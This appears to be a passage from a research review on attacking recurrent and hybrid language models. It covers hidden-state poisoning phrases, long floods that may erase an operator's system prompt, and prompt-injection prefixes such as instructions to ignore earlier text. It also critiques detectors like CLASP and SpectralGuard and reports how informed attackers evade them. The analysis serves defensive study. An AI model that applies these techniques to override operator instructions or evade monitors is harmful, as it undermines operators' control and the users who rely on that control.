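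| How the remark appeared | Mamba-2's score |
|---|---|
| As an answer | 0.017 |
| As an answer, after a line break | 0.083 |
| As a message from the user, after a line break | 0.175 |

The remark has nothing to do with memory. Le Mercier and colleagues note that the label marking it as an answer does harm by itself, and that an instruction to ignore earlier text adds to the harm. Deleting the colon after that label in one of the most effective attacks raised the score from 0 to 0.142. A colon after other labels did no comparable harm, so the colon can't be erasing the state on its own, and the effect must come from combining it with the answer label.

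For Mamba, the search included ten pairs of phrases in which one version was about forgetting or ignoring the earlier text and the other about remembering or using it. These averages come from the published scores, all with the reminder:

| Inserted phrase | Mamba's average score |
|---|---|
| Ten phrases about forgetting or ignoring | 0.094 |
| Their ten counterparts about remembering or using | 0.138 |
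| Eight unrelated everyday phrases | 0.164 |

Mamba scored lower with the forgetting version in nine of the ten pairs, so meaning seems to matter. But it also scored well below its clean result of 0.275 with the everyday phrases, which included greetings and a sentence about an orchestra rehearsal. The comparison isn't exact, because scores for phrases used in both the main test and the search tended to be about 0.03 lower in the search. Even allowing for that, an irrelevant sentence apparently lowered Mamba's score by about a third.

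Most of the measured damage may therefore come from the interruption itself rather than from the attacking content of the phrases. Not every interruption is this damaging, since some short neutral notes formatted as system messages scored as high as 0.267. Still, an empty space is the wrong control for a study of attacking phrases. Comparing each phrase with a neutral one of the same length and layout would give a much fairer estimate of its effect.

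Given this evidence, the phrases seem more likely to work through a learned association than simply because they happen to consist of strongly erasing tokens. In ordinary web text, a finished answer often ends one exercise, and the next exercise is unrelated. A model trained on this pattern may therefore learn to stop relying on earlier text once an answer is finished.

Real erasure is still possible. Above the first layer, the selection gates depend on what the model has computed from the text so far. The model may have learned to open these gates when text looks like a boundary, and that association would then cause the erasure. A Transformer could learn the same association, but its cache would still hold the abstract.

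The other possibility is that the information remains in the state but the model stops using it. The results with the reminder weakly support this. After the phrase that did the most damage without the reminder, placing the reminder before the questions raised Mamba's score from 0.017 to 0.150, while its clean score rose only from 0.242 to 0.275. A reminder can't restore information the state no longer holds. However, it repeats the title of the target abstract, which might help with some questions, and a single difference of this size could be chance. If the result is replicated, calling hidden state poisoning irreversible is too strong for part of the effect.

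Two methods described earlier could test this more directly. A decoder trained to reconstruct text from Mamba's states could show whether the state still contains the abstract after the phrase. Researchers could also copy gate values from a prompt with a harmless phrase into one with an attacking phrase of the same length, as Yarden and colleagues did with phonebooks. If the score recovered, the gates would be the cause of the drop.

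### From a few chosen tokens to a long flood

A poisoning phrase and a flood both weaken an old instruction by multiplying it by each token's retention factor. To reduce a channel's old content to 1%, each token in a six-token phrase would have to keep no more than 46% of it, while each token in a 10,000-token flood could keep as much as 99.95%. The phrase therefore needs tokens with an extreme effect, but ordinary text might be enough for the flood.

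This difference matters most in channels that decay slowly, where an instruction has the best chance of lasting. If a channel keeps 99.99% of its content at a typical token, an attacker would need gates about 7,700 times as large as usual to reduce that content to 1% in six tokens. The vocabulary may contain no tokens that produce such gates, but a flood of 46,000 typical tokens would have the same effect. So a model could resist every short phrase and still lose its system prompt to a long document. A model could also resist long documents but lose its prompt to a short phrase, if it keeps its gates nearly closed during irrelevant text but opens them wide at anything that looks like a boundary.

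A phrase's effect also seems to depend on the model. With the reminder in place, the invented report of memory loss lowered Mamba's score from 0.275 to 0.150 but raised Mamba-2's from 0.117 to 0.167. An attacker may therefore have to find a new phrase for each model, and perhaps another after each round of training. A flood should transfer more easily because it relies on ordinary gate values and limited capacity, though the length it needs will vary.

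Even the clean prompts in RoBench-25 contain a small flood of six irrelevant abstracts between the target and the questions, which may partly explain Mamba's low clean score. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* used reconstructions to show that such losses can occur without an attacker. Le Mercier and colleagues ran their test with zero to six distracting abstracts. The clean scores across those lengths would measure the effect of ordinary text alone, and the scores with a phrase would show whether it adds to that effect or only makes it happen sooner.

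Even six abstracts almost fill the 2,048-token window of Mamba and Pythia, so the experiments can't show what happens over tens of thousands of tokens. The full set of 120 abstracts is about 32,000 tokens long, enough to test a modest flood on a larger model. Replacing the target abstract with an operator's rule would make the test even more like a system prompt. The results could differ, because a state that has lost the details of an abstract may still hold the gist of a rule.

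The two attacks should differ more in their effects on delta-rule models. A six-token phrase could erase at most six of the 128 key directions in one of Kimi K3's heads, unless it also lowered the retention factors, but a long and varied text could cover all 128.

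## Whether attention layers protect hybrid models

A poisoning phrase or a flood can change a recurrent layer's state, but it can't alter the entries an attention layer has already stored. A hybrid therefore keeps a second record of the system prompt. If the recurrent layers have lost an instruction, an attention layer could retrieve it and pass it to the layers above, which would write it into their states again.

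That record can contain more than the individual words, because an attention layer computes each token's key and value from the output of the layers below at that token. The entry for the last token of the system prompt may therefore hold a summary of the whole prompt, computed from the recurrent states before the attacker's text changed them.

Attention layers can still fail to recover information lost from the recurrent states. Damaged states could cause an attention layer to read the wrong entries in its cache. Some hybrids, including Google's RecurrentGemma, use sliding-window attention, which reads only the most recent tokens, so a long flood pushes the system prompt outside the window. Any recurrent layers after the last attention layer can use only that layer's output and their own states.

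### How much attention a hybrid needs, and where

Hybrid models look up earlier text almost entirely through attention. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention layers of two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6, and the models' accuracy at finding an item in a text fell to 0%. Accuracy stayed close to perfect when only 15% of the attention heads were active.

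If so few heads are enough, their placement may matter more than their number. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, traced where in the network a lookup happens. They gave models lists of facts, for example that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball was. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model has to work out her name and then use it to find the garden. They copied the model's internal representation at the last token into its run on a second list, where Alice was somewhere else. If the model then gave her location from the second list, the copy had carried her name and not a finished answer.

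They repeated this at every layer and found that the name turned into a place at an attention layer in all twelve models. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the change, although only 4 of the 28 layers that combine information across tokens use attention. In all five sequential hybrids, which alternate attention and recurrent layers, most of the change happened in about two attention layers late in the network, even in RecurrentGemma, which has twelve attention layers. Adding more attention layers early in the network might therefore protect a model very little.

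The recurrent layers carried the name to the attention layer. When Kale and colleagues replaced the output of a few recurrent layers with output from a story about Bob, attention partly retrieved Bob's location instead. This supports the suggestion in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that recurrent layers build the query for attention. Granite-H relied on only one of the three recurrent layers the researchers picked out, while Nemotron-H relied on several and may be harder to misdirect.

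Between two and eight recurrent layers came after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, these layers could also look up facts in their own memory. Swapping Alice's and Bob's locations in that memory multiplied the odds of the wrong location, relative to the right one, by up to 2.7, but usually didn't change the model's first choice. The swap had a larger effect when the researchers also removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. The share of stories in which the wrong location became the first choice then rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H and by 1 to 11 points in the other three. If an attacker corrupted only these late memories, attention would probably outweigh the effect in most cases.

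Parallel hybrids avoid part of this problem by running attention and recurrence side by side in the same layer, so no recurrent layer comes after the last attention layer. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) compares the two layouts and notes that hybrids in general recall earlier text better than pure state-space models.

### Jamba and Nemotron after a poisoning phrase

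Le Mercier and colleagues ran their poisoning benchmark on two hybrids. One of them, Jamba-1.7-Mini, has 52 billion parameters and one attention layer in every eight layers. It answered at least 239 of the 240 questions correctly in every setting, and none of the seven plain-language phrases reduced its number of correct answers by more than one.

This is consistent with attention protecting hybrid models, but it doesn't show that Jamba's recurrent states retained the abstract. Its predecessor, Jamba-Mini-1.6, couldn't retrieve anything with attention switched off. Jamba probably answers these questions from its attention cache, so a phrase could erase the abstract from every recurrent state without changing any answers.

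Reading the states directly would settle this, and it doesn't require a trained decoder. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, translate a Mamba model's recurrent state into the words the model is inclined to produce. They found that earlier words in an 80-word list could remain readable in the state at later positions.

The other hybrid, Nemotron-3-Nano, has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. It has 6 attention layers and 23 Mamba-2 layers, a larger share of attention than Jamba has. Le Mercier and colleagues tested it only with the reminder before the questions, and allowed it to answer only "True" or "False". It scored 0.892 on clean prompts and between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the phrases. The seventh phrase, a fake system alert with an instruction to disregard everything above, lowered the score to 0.683.

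The seventh phrase reduced the number of correct answers from 227 to 202 out of 240, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But two other phrases raised the number to 240, which chance doesn't easily explain either, and it's unclear why an attack would help. Until someone explains those gains, the clean score of 227 is an unreliable baseline.

The seventh phrase is also the one whose punctuation caused the scoring error on Mamba. That error marked nearly all of Mamba's answers as wrong, so it probably doesn't explain a loss of 25 answers on Nemotron, but the raw answers are worth checking. Nemotron was instruction-tuned, so it may instead have partly followed the instruction to disregard the abstract while the abstract was still in its memory.

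Le Mercier and colleagues expected Nemotron's larger share of attention to help it recover, but of the two hybrids, only Nemotron lost accuracy. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the hybrids also differ in size, training and type of recurrent layer. A proper test would vary the share of attention in otherwise identical models.

### The phrase that broke Jamba

One phrase, the optimized one with a control token that marks the end of a document, did reduce Jamba's score to 0. It did the same to Pythia, which has no recurrent state to overwrite.

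A model that sees this token between unrelated documents in training can learn that the text before it is unrelated to the text after it. A Transformer could apply this by giving the earlier tokens very little attention. Jamba's own attention layers may have done the same, so its collapse doesn't show that recurrence was the cause. Le Mercier and colleagues agree that the failure probably has mixed causes.

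Pythia's collapse is weak evidence because its clean score was already near chance. Three instruction-tuned Transformers withstood the phrase, but they may not have faced the same attack. Each model family reserves its own strings as control tokens, and Llama 3 uses a different end-of-text marker, so the two Llama models probably processed the string as ordinary text. The same may be true of Nemotron, which scored 0.958 with the control token alone. A fairer test would use each model's own end-of-text marker.

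### Prompt injection on Jamba and two Llamas

To gather evidence without control tokens, Le Mercier and colleagues used an existing benchmark for prompt injection. A model receives a task, such as deciding whether a message is spam, but an attacker has planted a second task in the text it has to process. The attacker can put text before the planted task to make the model more likely to switch to it. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how well the model carries out the attacker's task. The table gives the score for each kind of preceding text, with the ratio to the plain injection in brackets.

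| Text before the attacker's task | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters, such as line breaks | 0.565 (×1.15) | 0.467 (×1.16) | 0.388 (×1.43) |
| An instruction to ignore earlier text | 0.612 (×1.25) | 0.498 (×1.24) | 0.142 (×0.52) |
| An imitation of a finished answer | 0.713 (×1.46) | 0.380 (×0.94) | 0.398 (×1.46) |
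| All three combined | 0.743 (×1.52) | 0.510 (×1.27) | 0.165 (×0.61) |

The combined text resembles a poisoning phrase. It helped the attacker most on Jamba and backfired on the larger Llama, so Le Mercier and colleagues regard this result as clean evidence of a weakness specific to state-space models.

This is hard to accept because none of the three strategies, taken separately, had an effect that appeared only in Jamba, the hybrid. Escape characters and the instruction to ignore earlier text raised success by nearly the same ratio on Jamba and the 8B Llama, which has no recurrent layers. The imitation answer affected those two models differently, but it raised success on the 70B Llama by the same ratio as on Jamba.

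Jamba does stand out when all three are combined. Success rose by 0.253 on Jamba and 0.107 on the 8B Llama, and fell by 0.107 on the 70B Llama. But the two Llamas differ from each other more than Jamba differs from the 8B model. Two pure Transformers from the same developer can evidently react in opposite ways, so Jamba's difference from either could easily come from training or size. Wang and Reid, whose comparison includes Mamba models, Pythia and a Nemotron hybrid, caution that comparing finished models doesn't separate architecture from training, scale or competence.

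The scores are also uncertain, with most standard deviations around 0.1 or more. If these describe the spread over the nine pairings of three tasks, and the pairings are independent, Jamba's rise is nearly four standard errors from zero, but the gap between its rise and the 8B Llama's is less than two.

Even if the gap is real, we can't tell from the scores how the text works on Jamba. It may erase the original task from the recurrent state, or it may lead the model to treat that task as finished. Asking Jamba to name its original task wouldn't fully separate these explanations, because it could read the answer from its cache. A better test would be to restore the recurrent state from just before the attacking text. If Jamba then returned to its original task, that would show that the change in the state had caused the switch.

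### Facts in the cache, rules in the state

Jamba retained facts when given phrases much like those that made it abandon its task. Attention layers may protect a hybrid model's memory for facts much better than its ability to stay on task.

In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how well a hybrid model performs with only one route to earlier text. They let Qwen3.5-4B process a document normally, but when it reached the question, they blocked either the attention layers' access to the document or the recurrent state carried over from it. The contexts in these question-answering tests averaged 84,000 tokens. They also blocked each route in a text adventure game called Quest, and repeated both tests after fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or successful games.

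| Task | Both routes | Attention only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, before fine-tuning | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Questions, after fine-tuning | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Quest, before fine-tuning | 27.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Quest, after fine-tuning | 78.5 | 52.0 | 4.0 |

The attention-only column gives a rough idea of what would remain if an attack wiped the recurrent state. The model kept about two thirds of its accuracy on questions. In the game, which requires combining many observations, it kept less than a quarter before fine-tuning and two thirds afterwards. A real attack might do more damage because it would fill the state with the attacker's content instead of leaving it blank.

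Attention also helped more when the answer appeared word for word in the document. With attention alone, the model kept 63% of its accuracy on these questions and 46% on the others. It kept 60% on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several. An agent whose system prompt lists the tools it may use would probably withstand flooding better than one that has to combine several conditions to make a decision.

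Lee and colleagues tried to make hybrid models use their recurrent state more by adding training steps in which attention couldn't see the earlier text. This raised average accuracy by 3.9 points on Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 points on a small Nemotron-H model. They ran no attacks, so it remains open whether a model that relies more on its state is easier to poison or learns to keep important content there more securely.

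Rules about how to respond are less safe in the cache. The language experiments described earlier used two small models, but Afendulev and colleagues also ran them on larger models and other architectures. The table gives percentages. In the last column, the cache and the state came from prompts that required different languages. Kimi-Linear-48B is an earlier Moonshot model with the same type of recurrent layer as Kimi K3.

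| Model | Follows the rule normally | With the cache only | With the state only | Follows the state's rule in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 94 | 0 | 77 | 98–100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 8 | 83 | 95–96 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 97 | 1 | 72 | 94–96 |
| Jamba2-3B | 63 | 7 | 55 | 90–92 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 96 | 25 | 41 | 71–72 |

The conflict test resembles a successful attack on a hybrid. The cache still holds the operator's rule, but the state holds someone else's, and the model nearly always follows the state. If other rules work the same way, an attacker wouldn't need to alter the cache. A hybrid could then pass a test of remembered facts, as Jamba did, and still be easy to redirect.

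These results may not carry over to real attacks or to larger models. The researchers gave each model a state that contained no trace of the first rule, which real attacking text may not achieve. They tested short prompts and harmless rules. The state's influence was also weaker in larger models in both families that they tested at several sizes. In Falcon-H1, a parallel hybrid, the share of answers that followed the state's language fell from 99–100% at 3 billion parameters to 71–72% at 34 billion. In Qwen3.5 it fell from 100% at 4 billion to 95–96% at 27 billion. The figures for the largest models come from a single run each, but they leave open the possibility that a model as large as Kimi K3 gives more weight to rules in its cache.

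Attention layers preserve the attacker's text as well as the operator's. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that attention had the dominant effect when researchers steered in-context learning layer by layer in two hybrid models. If this also holds for learning from harmful dialogues, the recurrent layers' limited memory would do little to weaken a many-shot jailbreak on a hybrid, because the attention cache would still hold every dialogue.

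### Vulnerability scans with Garak

Garak is an open-source scanner that sends a model prompts designed to expose known weaknesses. *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare nine models in three groups, each with similar training data. The first group had five models of about 2.7 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public dataset: Mamba, Mamba-2, two Transformers (Pythia and Transformer++) and a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention. The second paired Falcon-Mamba-7B with the Transformer Falcon-7B. The third paired Llama-3.2-3B with Llamba-3B, a Mamba-2 model distilled from a Transformer (trained to imitate its outputs).

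They ran four attacks and sent every prompt 25 times, because the models' answers vary. Many Garak prompts are near-duplicates, so a simple average can mislead. If ten versions of one request always succeed and two unrelated requests always fail, the simple average is 83%, although only one of three distinct requests works. The researchers therefore grouped prompts by meaning, assumed the same success probability p_k for every prompt in group k, and averaged over the S groups:

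p = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_S) / S

The number of groups is uncertain, so the method uses many values and gives more weight to those that fit the results. On prompts held back for checking, grouping improved the predictions for all four attacks on both Mamba and Pythia. For one attack on Mamba, the expected log probability of the results rose from −567.3 to −96.8.

The paper plots the success rates with 90% credible intervals and describes in words how the rates differ. The table summarizes these differences for models with similar training data.

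| What the attack tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the model print raw control codes, which can disrupt other software | Falcon-Mamba was more vulnerable than Falcon. Mamba and, less clearly, Mamba-2 were slightly more vulnerable than the rest of their group |
| Make the model leak other text by asking it to repeat a word forever | Transformers were generally more vulnerable, except Transformer++. Llamba was more robust than Llama |
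| Override a translation task with a hidden instruction | Transformers were generally more robust, except Transformer++ |
| Make the model write code that uses packages that don't exist | Transformers were generally more robust, except Transformer++ |

Only the translation attack involves competing instructions. Pure Transformers generally resisted it better, but mixing attention layers with Mamba-2 layers gave no obvious protection. Llewellyn and colleagues compared models with similar ability in mathematics. Among those of middling ability, the models with any Mamba-2 layers, including the hybrid, appeared the most vulnerable to this attack.

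Transformer++ is the exception in three of the four rows, even though it shares its basic architecture and training data with Pythia. Its design and training recipe resemble Llama's more closely, and such details apparently matter about as much as the choice between attention and recurrence. The scans also used short prompts on models without safety training, so they can't show whether a long input makes a recurrent model lose its system prompt or whether any of these architectures weakens refusals.

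### Safety after conversion or further training

Developers can convert a trained Transformer into a recurrent model instead of training one from scratch. The comparison between Llamba and Llama is the closest thing to a security test of such a conversion. Conversion seems to have changed which attacks the model is more vulnerable to, without making it more vulnerable to all of them. Among models with similar mathematical ability, Llamba was substantially more robust than the others to the control-code and repetition attacks, but less robust to the attack involving nonexistent packages.

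A limited search found no study of whether refusals survive a change from attention to recurrent layers, but there is some reason for concern. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken the refusals of a model that already had safety training. The model follows instructions better but also complies with more harmful requests, and the prompt template used during training can make this worse. The experiments didn't convert attention layers, and they trained only a small set of added weights. But a conversion that relies on distillation could have the same side effect if its training texts contain few harmful requests.

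Fine-tuning may weaken the protection that well-placed attention layers give a hybrid. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a hybrid on step-by-step reasoning can break its recall of distant text. The proposed repair restores weights in selected attention layers. For pure attention models, the paper selects these layers by setting the query and key weights of one layer at a time to zero, measuring how much retrieval suffers, and taking the most important quarter. In the question-answering tests by Lee and colleagues, however, fine-tuning improved the use of attention. The effect may depend on whether the training examples require the model to look far back. A developer who fine-tunes a hybrid on short reasoning problems would therefore need to recheck whether it can find its system prompt after a long input.

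## Detecting attacks from the model's internal activity

When a text makes a recurrent model forget, it changes internal values that the operator can measure. A detector that responds to those changes should be harder to evade than a list of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword a phrase endlessly. Researchers have proposed several detectors that read a model's internal activity, but these look for short attack phrases or harmful requests, and their published tests don't include a long flood of ordinary text.

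### Output norms in Mamba's middle blocks

Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, called blocks, and each passes a long list of numbers to the next. Le Mercier and colleagues measured the size, or norm, of this list at the token right after each of their seven plain-language phrases, and did the same for clean prompts. In blocks 28 to 37, larger norms went with lower scores on their reading test, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.97. They propose monitoring these norms to detect attacks but didn't build a detector.

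The table shows block 29, which had the strongest correlation.

| Phrase | Norm in block 29 | Score with the reminder | Score without the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.49 | 0.275 | 0.242 |
| First | 9.80 | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Second | 11.27 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Third | 10.73 | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| Fourth | 10.13 | 0.150 | 0.017 |
| Fifth | 10.55 | 0.150 | 0.067 |
| Sixth | 10.22 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
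| Seventh | 12.06 | 0 (scoring error) | 0 (scoring error) |

The scores with the reminder reproduce the published correlation of −0.97 only if the seventh phrase counts as 0. That phrase produced the largest norm, and its zeros came from the scoring error described earlier. The corrected averages imply a score of about 0.27 with the reminder, almost the same as on clean prompts, so a detector based on the norm would react most strongly to a phrase that did hardly any damage. Replacing the 0 with 0.27 shrinks the correlation to about −0.1.

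Leaving out the seventh phrase gives a correlation of −0.94 with the reminder and −0.66 without it. The norms are the same in both cases, because the reminder comes later in the prompt and can't affect them. With only seven points, a correlation of −0.94 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.64 to −0.99, even before allowing for the selection of the best ten of 64 blocks. The ten blocks also aren't independent confirmations, since each block adds to the output of the one before.

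Building a working detector would also require measuring how much the norm varies in harmless text. The weakest phrase raised the norm only from 9.49 to 9.80, and a change of subject or a line of code might raise it as much.

### CLASP

The same team later built a detector, *CLASP*, that uses much more information from the block outputs than their norm. It runs a separate copy of Mamba-2.8B over each document before the protected model reads it. The operator can therefore protect any kind of model without access to its internals.

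The detector is trained on 2,483 résumés of about 1,268 tokens each, in three versions. The first is the original. The second adds one or two attacking phrases, drawn from a set of 15, at random positions. The third adds harmless phrases of similar form at the same positions, so that the detector doesn't simply learn to treat any inserted line as suspicious. The three versions total nearly 9.5 million tokens, of which about 0.5% belong to attacking phrases.

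To choose what to measure, the researchers looked for positions in the block outputs that were among the 32 most active at least five percentage points more often on attacking tokens than on clean text. They found 13, most of them in the last few blocks. For each token, CLASP records these values and 14 summary statistics, such as the mean and the norm, for each of 26 blocks. This gives 409 numbers, and the standard version keeps the 200 most useful. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, then estimates the probability that the token belongs to an attack. CLASP flags a document if any token's probability exceeds a threshold.

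The table gives the results for whole documents, in percent. Precision is the share of flagged documents that contained an attack, recall is the share of attacked documents that CLASP flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A third of the test documents contained an attack. The last column shows what the results would be if only one document in a hundred did.

| Phrases in the test | F1 | Precision | Recall | Precision if 1 in 100 documents is attacked |
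|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seen in training | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 71 |
| One phrase held out (average) | 96.9 | 97.7 | 96.3 | 46 |
| Commands to forget held out | 94.3 | 95.2 | 93.5 | 28 |
| Fake system and error messages held out | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 48 |
| Control tokens and safety language held out | 82.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 8 |

The last three rows average 91.6%, the paper's figure for structurally new phrases. In the worst of the three, CLASP would flag about 9% of harmless documents, so if attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false. Real documents might produce fewer false alarms, since half the harmless test documents contained a planted phrase designed to look like an attack.

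The result for one held-out phrase is weaker evidence about unseen attacks than it seems. The test sets also contained the other 14 phrases, which CLASP had learned, and only about a fifth of the text came from documents added because they contained the held-out phrase. The researchers also chose the best threshold for each experiment using its own test data. An operator facing a new kind of attack can't do that, and the researchers warn that a threshold tuned on known phrases will miss more of the new ones.

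It's also unclear whether CLASP detects memory loss. In Le Mercier and colleagues' published scores, one phrase labeled harmless, a statement that the text above is safe and has been kept, lowered Mamba's reading test score to 0.075. At least seven of the 15 phrases labeled as attacks did less damage. The phrase with the largest norm is also labeled as an attack, though it had almost no effect. Because CLASP was trained on these labels, it may have learned to recognize talk of forgetting, whether or not Mamba forgets anything. This would fit its tendency to wrongly flag the word "Write", which the researchers suspect Mamba associates with overwriting files.

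False alarms set off by talk of erased memories may not matter much in résumé screening, because such talk is suspicious in a résumé anyway. The other common false alarms are more worrying there. Semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I" can set them off, so the detector could penalize applicants for their writing style, and the researchers recommend that a person review every flag. They haven't tested CLASP on other types of document or other languages, or against an attacker who knows about it.

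CLASP processes 1,032 tokens per second with one GPU and 32 CPU cores, so a résumé takes just over a second. An input of a million tokens would take about 16 minutes, and the operator would have to split it into pieces because it would far exceed the 2,048-token window of the Mamba model inside CLASP.

### SpectralGuard

A more direct approach is to monitor the retention factors themselves. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) tracks the spectral radius ρ, the largest retention factor in each layer, at each token. If ρ is small, the layer is clearing everything it holds. The monitor has to run inside the protected model and slows generation by about 15%.

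The theory gives an upper limit on how many tokens old content can survive. For Mamba it reduces to

H ≤ log(‖h_0‖ / (ε √λ)) / log(1/ρ)

where ‖h_0‖ is the size of the old state, √λ limits how large the contribution of new inputs can become, and ε is the ratio between the two below which the old content counts as lost. This resembles the dominance bound of Le Mercier and colleagues. Bonetto reports that an attack lowered ρ from 0.98 to 0.32 and the limit from 1.17 million tokens to 45. The larger number can't be right. At 0.98 per token, content that starts out 100,000 times as large as the threshold is lost after about 570 tokens.

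A low ρ guarantees forgetting, but memory can also be lost while ρ is high. A single channel with a factor of 0.99 keeps ρ at 0.99 even if every other channel in the layer has just been wiped. Bonetto argues that an attacker who keeps ρ high must also leave the memory intact, but this is the converse of the bound and doesn't follow from it. Elsewhere in the paper, Bonetto concedes that later inputs can overwrite content while ρ stays high, and that the guarantee of catching every attack depends on an unproven assumption that effective attacks lower ρ.

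According to another theorem, every detector that uses only a model's outputs will miss some input that collapses the memory. The proof assumes that a numerical search for such an input succeeds, so the result is closer to a plausible conjecture than a theorem.

The monitor has two versions. The simple one raises an alarm when ρ in one layer falls below a threshold. The full one feeds statistics from all 24 layers of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters into a small classifier. Half the prompts in these tests were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.667.

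| Version | Attacker | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Unaware of the monitor | 70% | 67% | 0.619 |
| One layer | Knows the threshold | 30% | 32% | 0.370 |
| All layers | Unaware of the monitor | 98% | 6% | 0.961 |
| All layers | Knows the threshold | 96% | 6% | 0.950 |
| All layers | Knows the full monitor | 80% | 10% | 0.842 |
| Flag everything | Any | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |

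The one-layer version of the detector does worse than flagging every input, even when the attacker knows nothing about it. The full version looks useful if the tests measured what they were meant to.

There are several reasons to doubt this, starting with the reported effect of the attack. The paper says the attack lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%, but it gives these same two numbers for both step-by-step reasoning prompts and a test of recalling pairs. It also reports that the unattacked model solved 61.3% of a set of grade-school math problems and 48% of a set of programming tasks. These scores are implausibly high for such a small model, trained only to predict text from a public 2020 dataset. Because the scores before the attack aren't believable, the drops afterwards are weak evidence that the attack works.

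The detection tests may have used a different attack. According to the section on scaling, the tests compared 250 Wikipedia passages with 250 "word-shuffles", apparently texts with their words in scrambled order, and followed the same protocol as the main experiment. Telling scrambled words from fluent prose is much easier than recognizing a memory attack. A filter that measures how surprising a text is should also be able to do it, yet the paper reports an F1 of only 0.36 for such a filter. In a separate control experiment on GPT-2, a classifier that used only the words separated the attacks from the harmless prompts perfectly. Bonetto treats that experiment as inconclusive for this reason, but the same problem could affect the main results.

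The measured retention factors don't show a collapse either:

| Model | Average ρ, harmless text | Average ρ, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.9086 | 0.9090 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.9205 | 0.9211 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.8787 | 0.8778 |

A fall from 0.98 to 0.32 would be obvious in these values. However, they come from the first layer only, and Bonetto reports that the collapse happens mainly in layers 4 to 10, which might explain the difference. The full version could then be detecting a real effect in the deeper layers, but it could equally be detecting the statistics of scrambled text.

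To show that retention causes memory, Bonetto also capped ρ directly. Accuracy was 100% without a cap, 0% with ρ capped at 0.99 in every layer, and 2% with the same cap in a single layer. Lower caps, down to 0.50, made almost no further difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which prompts with a natural ρ of 0.95 or more gave over 80% accuracy. Mamba may depend on a few channels whose factors are much closer to 1 than the reported averages suggest, in which case those averages are the wrong thing to monitor. Alternatively, the intervention may break the model, since it rescales every factor in the layer. Checking whether the capped model could still write a normal sentence would help distinguish these explanations.

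Bonetto also tested the monitor on Zamba2-2.7B, a hybrid model. The average ρ was 0.294 on harmless prompts and 0.256 on attacks, and a threshold between these averages gave an F1 of 0.891. Harmless prompts averaged below the default alarm level of 0.30, so each architecture needs its own calibration. The test didn't measure whether the model had forgotten anything, and the model's attention layers could have kept the information available.

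Monitoring retention still seems sensible, because the model computes the exact retention factors anyway. But this paper gives little reason to trust 0.961, or 0.842 against informed attackers, as an estimate of how well monitoring works.

### A detector with a robustness guarantee

The detector in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) uses a state-space model to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, rather than looking for memory loss. It is designed to keep that classification provably stable when an attacker changes the input slightly.

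A small change to one token enters the classifier's state, and every later update carries it forward. If the updates shrink it each time, the total error stays bounded. With ‖A‖ as the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix A, and every number in the input changing by at most δ, the state can move by no more than

δ ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖)

as long as ‖A‖ is below 1. With ‖A‖ = 0.9, this is ten times the change that one token can cause. If ‖A‖ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the text and soon guarantees nothing. Thapliyal therefore adds a penalty during training that pushes ‖A‖ below 1. In a toy classifier for toxic comments, this raised the share of decisions with a guarantee from 41% to 59%. The guarantee covered only tiny changes, smaller than the average difference between a word and a misspelling of it.

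The proof also applies only to that toy model, which is linear and reads at most 64 tokens. The actual jailbreak detector has nonlinear parts that the proof doesn't cover. It looks up each token's entry in Mamba-130M's embedding table, without running Mamba, and passes the entries through two small state-space layers. It caught all the attacks on one benchmark and 99.4% and 98.8% of the harmful requests on two others.

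Thapliyal reports that a much simpler baseline, logistic regression on the average of the same embeddings, did as well or better, separating harmful from harmless prompts perfectly on all three benchmarks. Averaging discards word order, so the recurrent layers contribute nothing to detection here. The benchmarks may also be too easy. At its default threshold, the state-space detector gave false alarms on 55.7% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects such as security or medicine. A higher threshold reduced this to 1%, and the detector still caught 99% of attacks. Attackers who could replace individual words and see the detector's score evaded it on 93% of direct requests, and those who could also see its weights evaded it on all of them.

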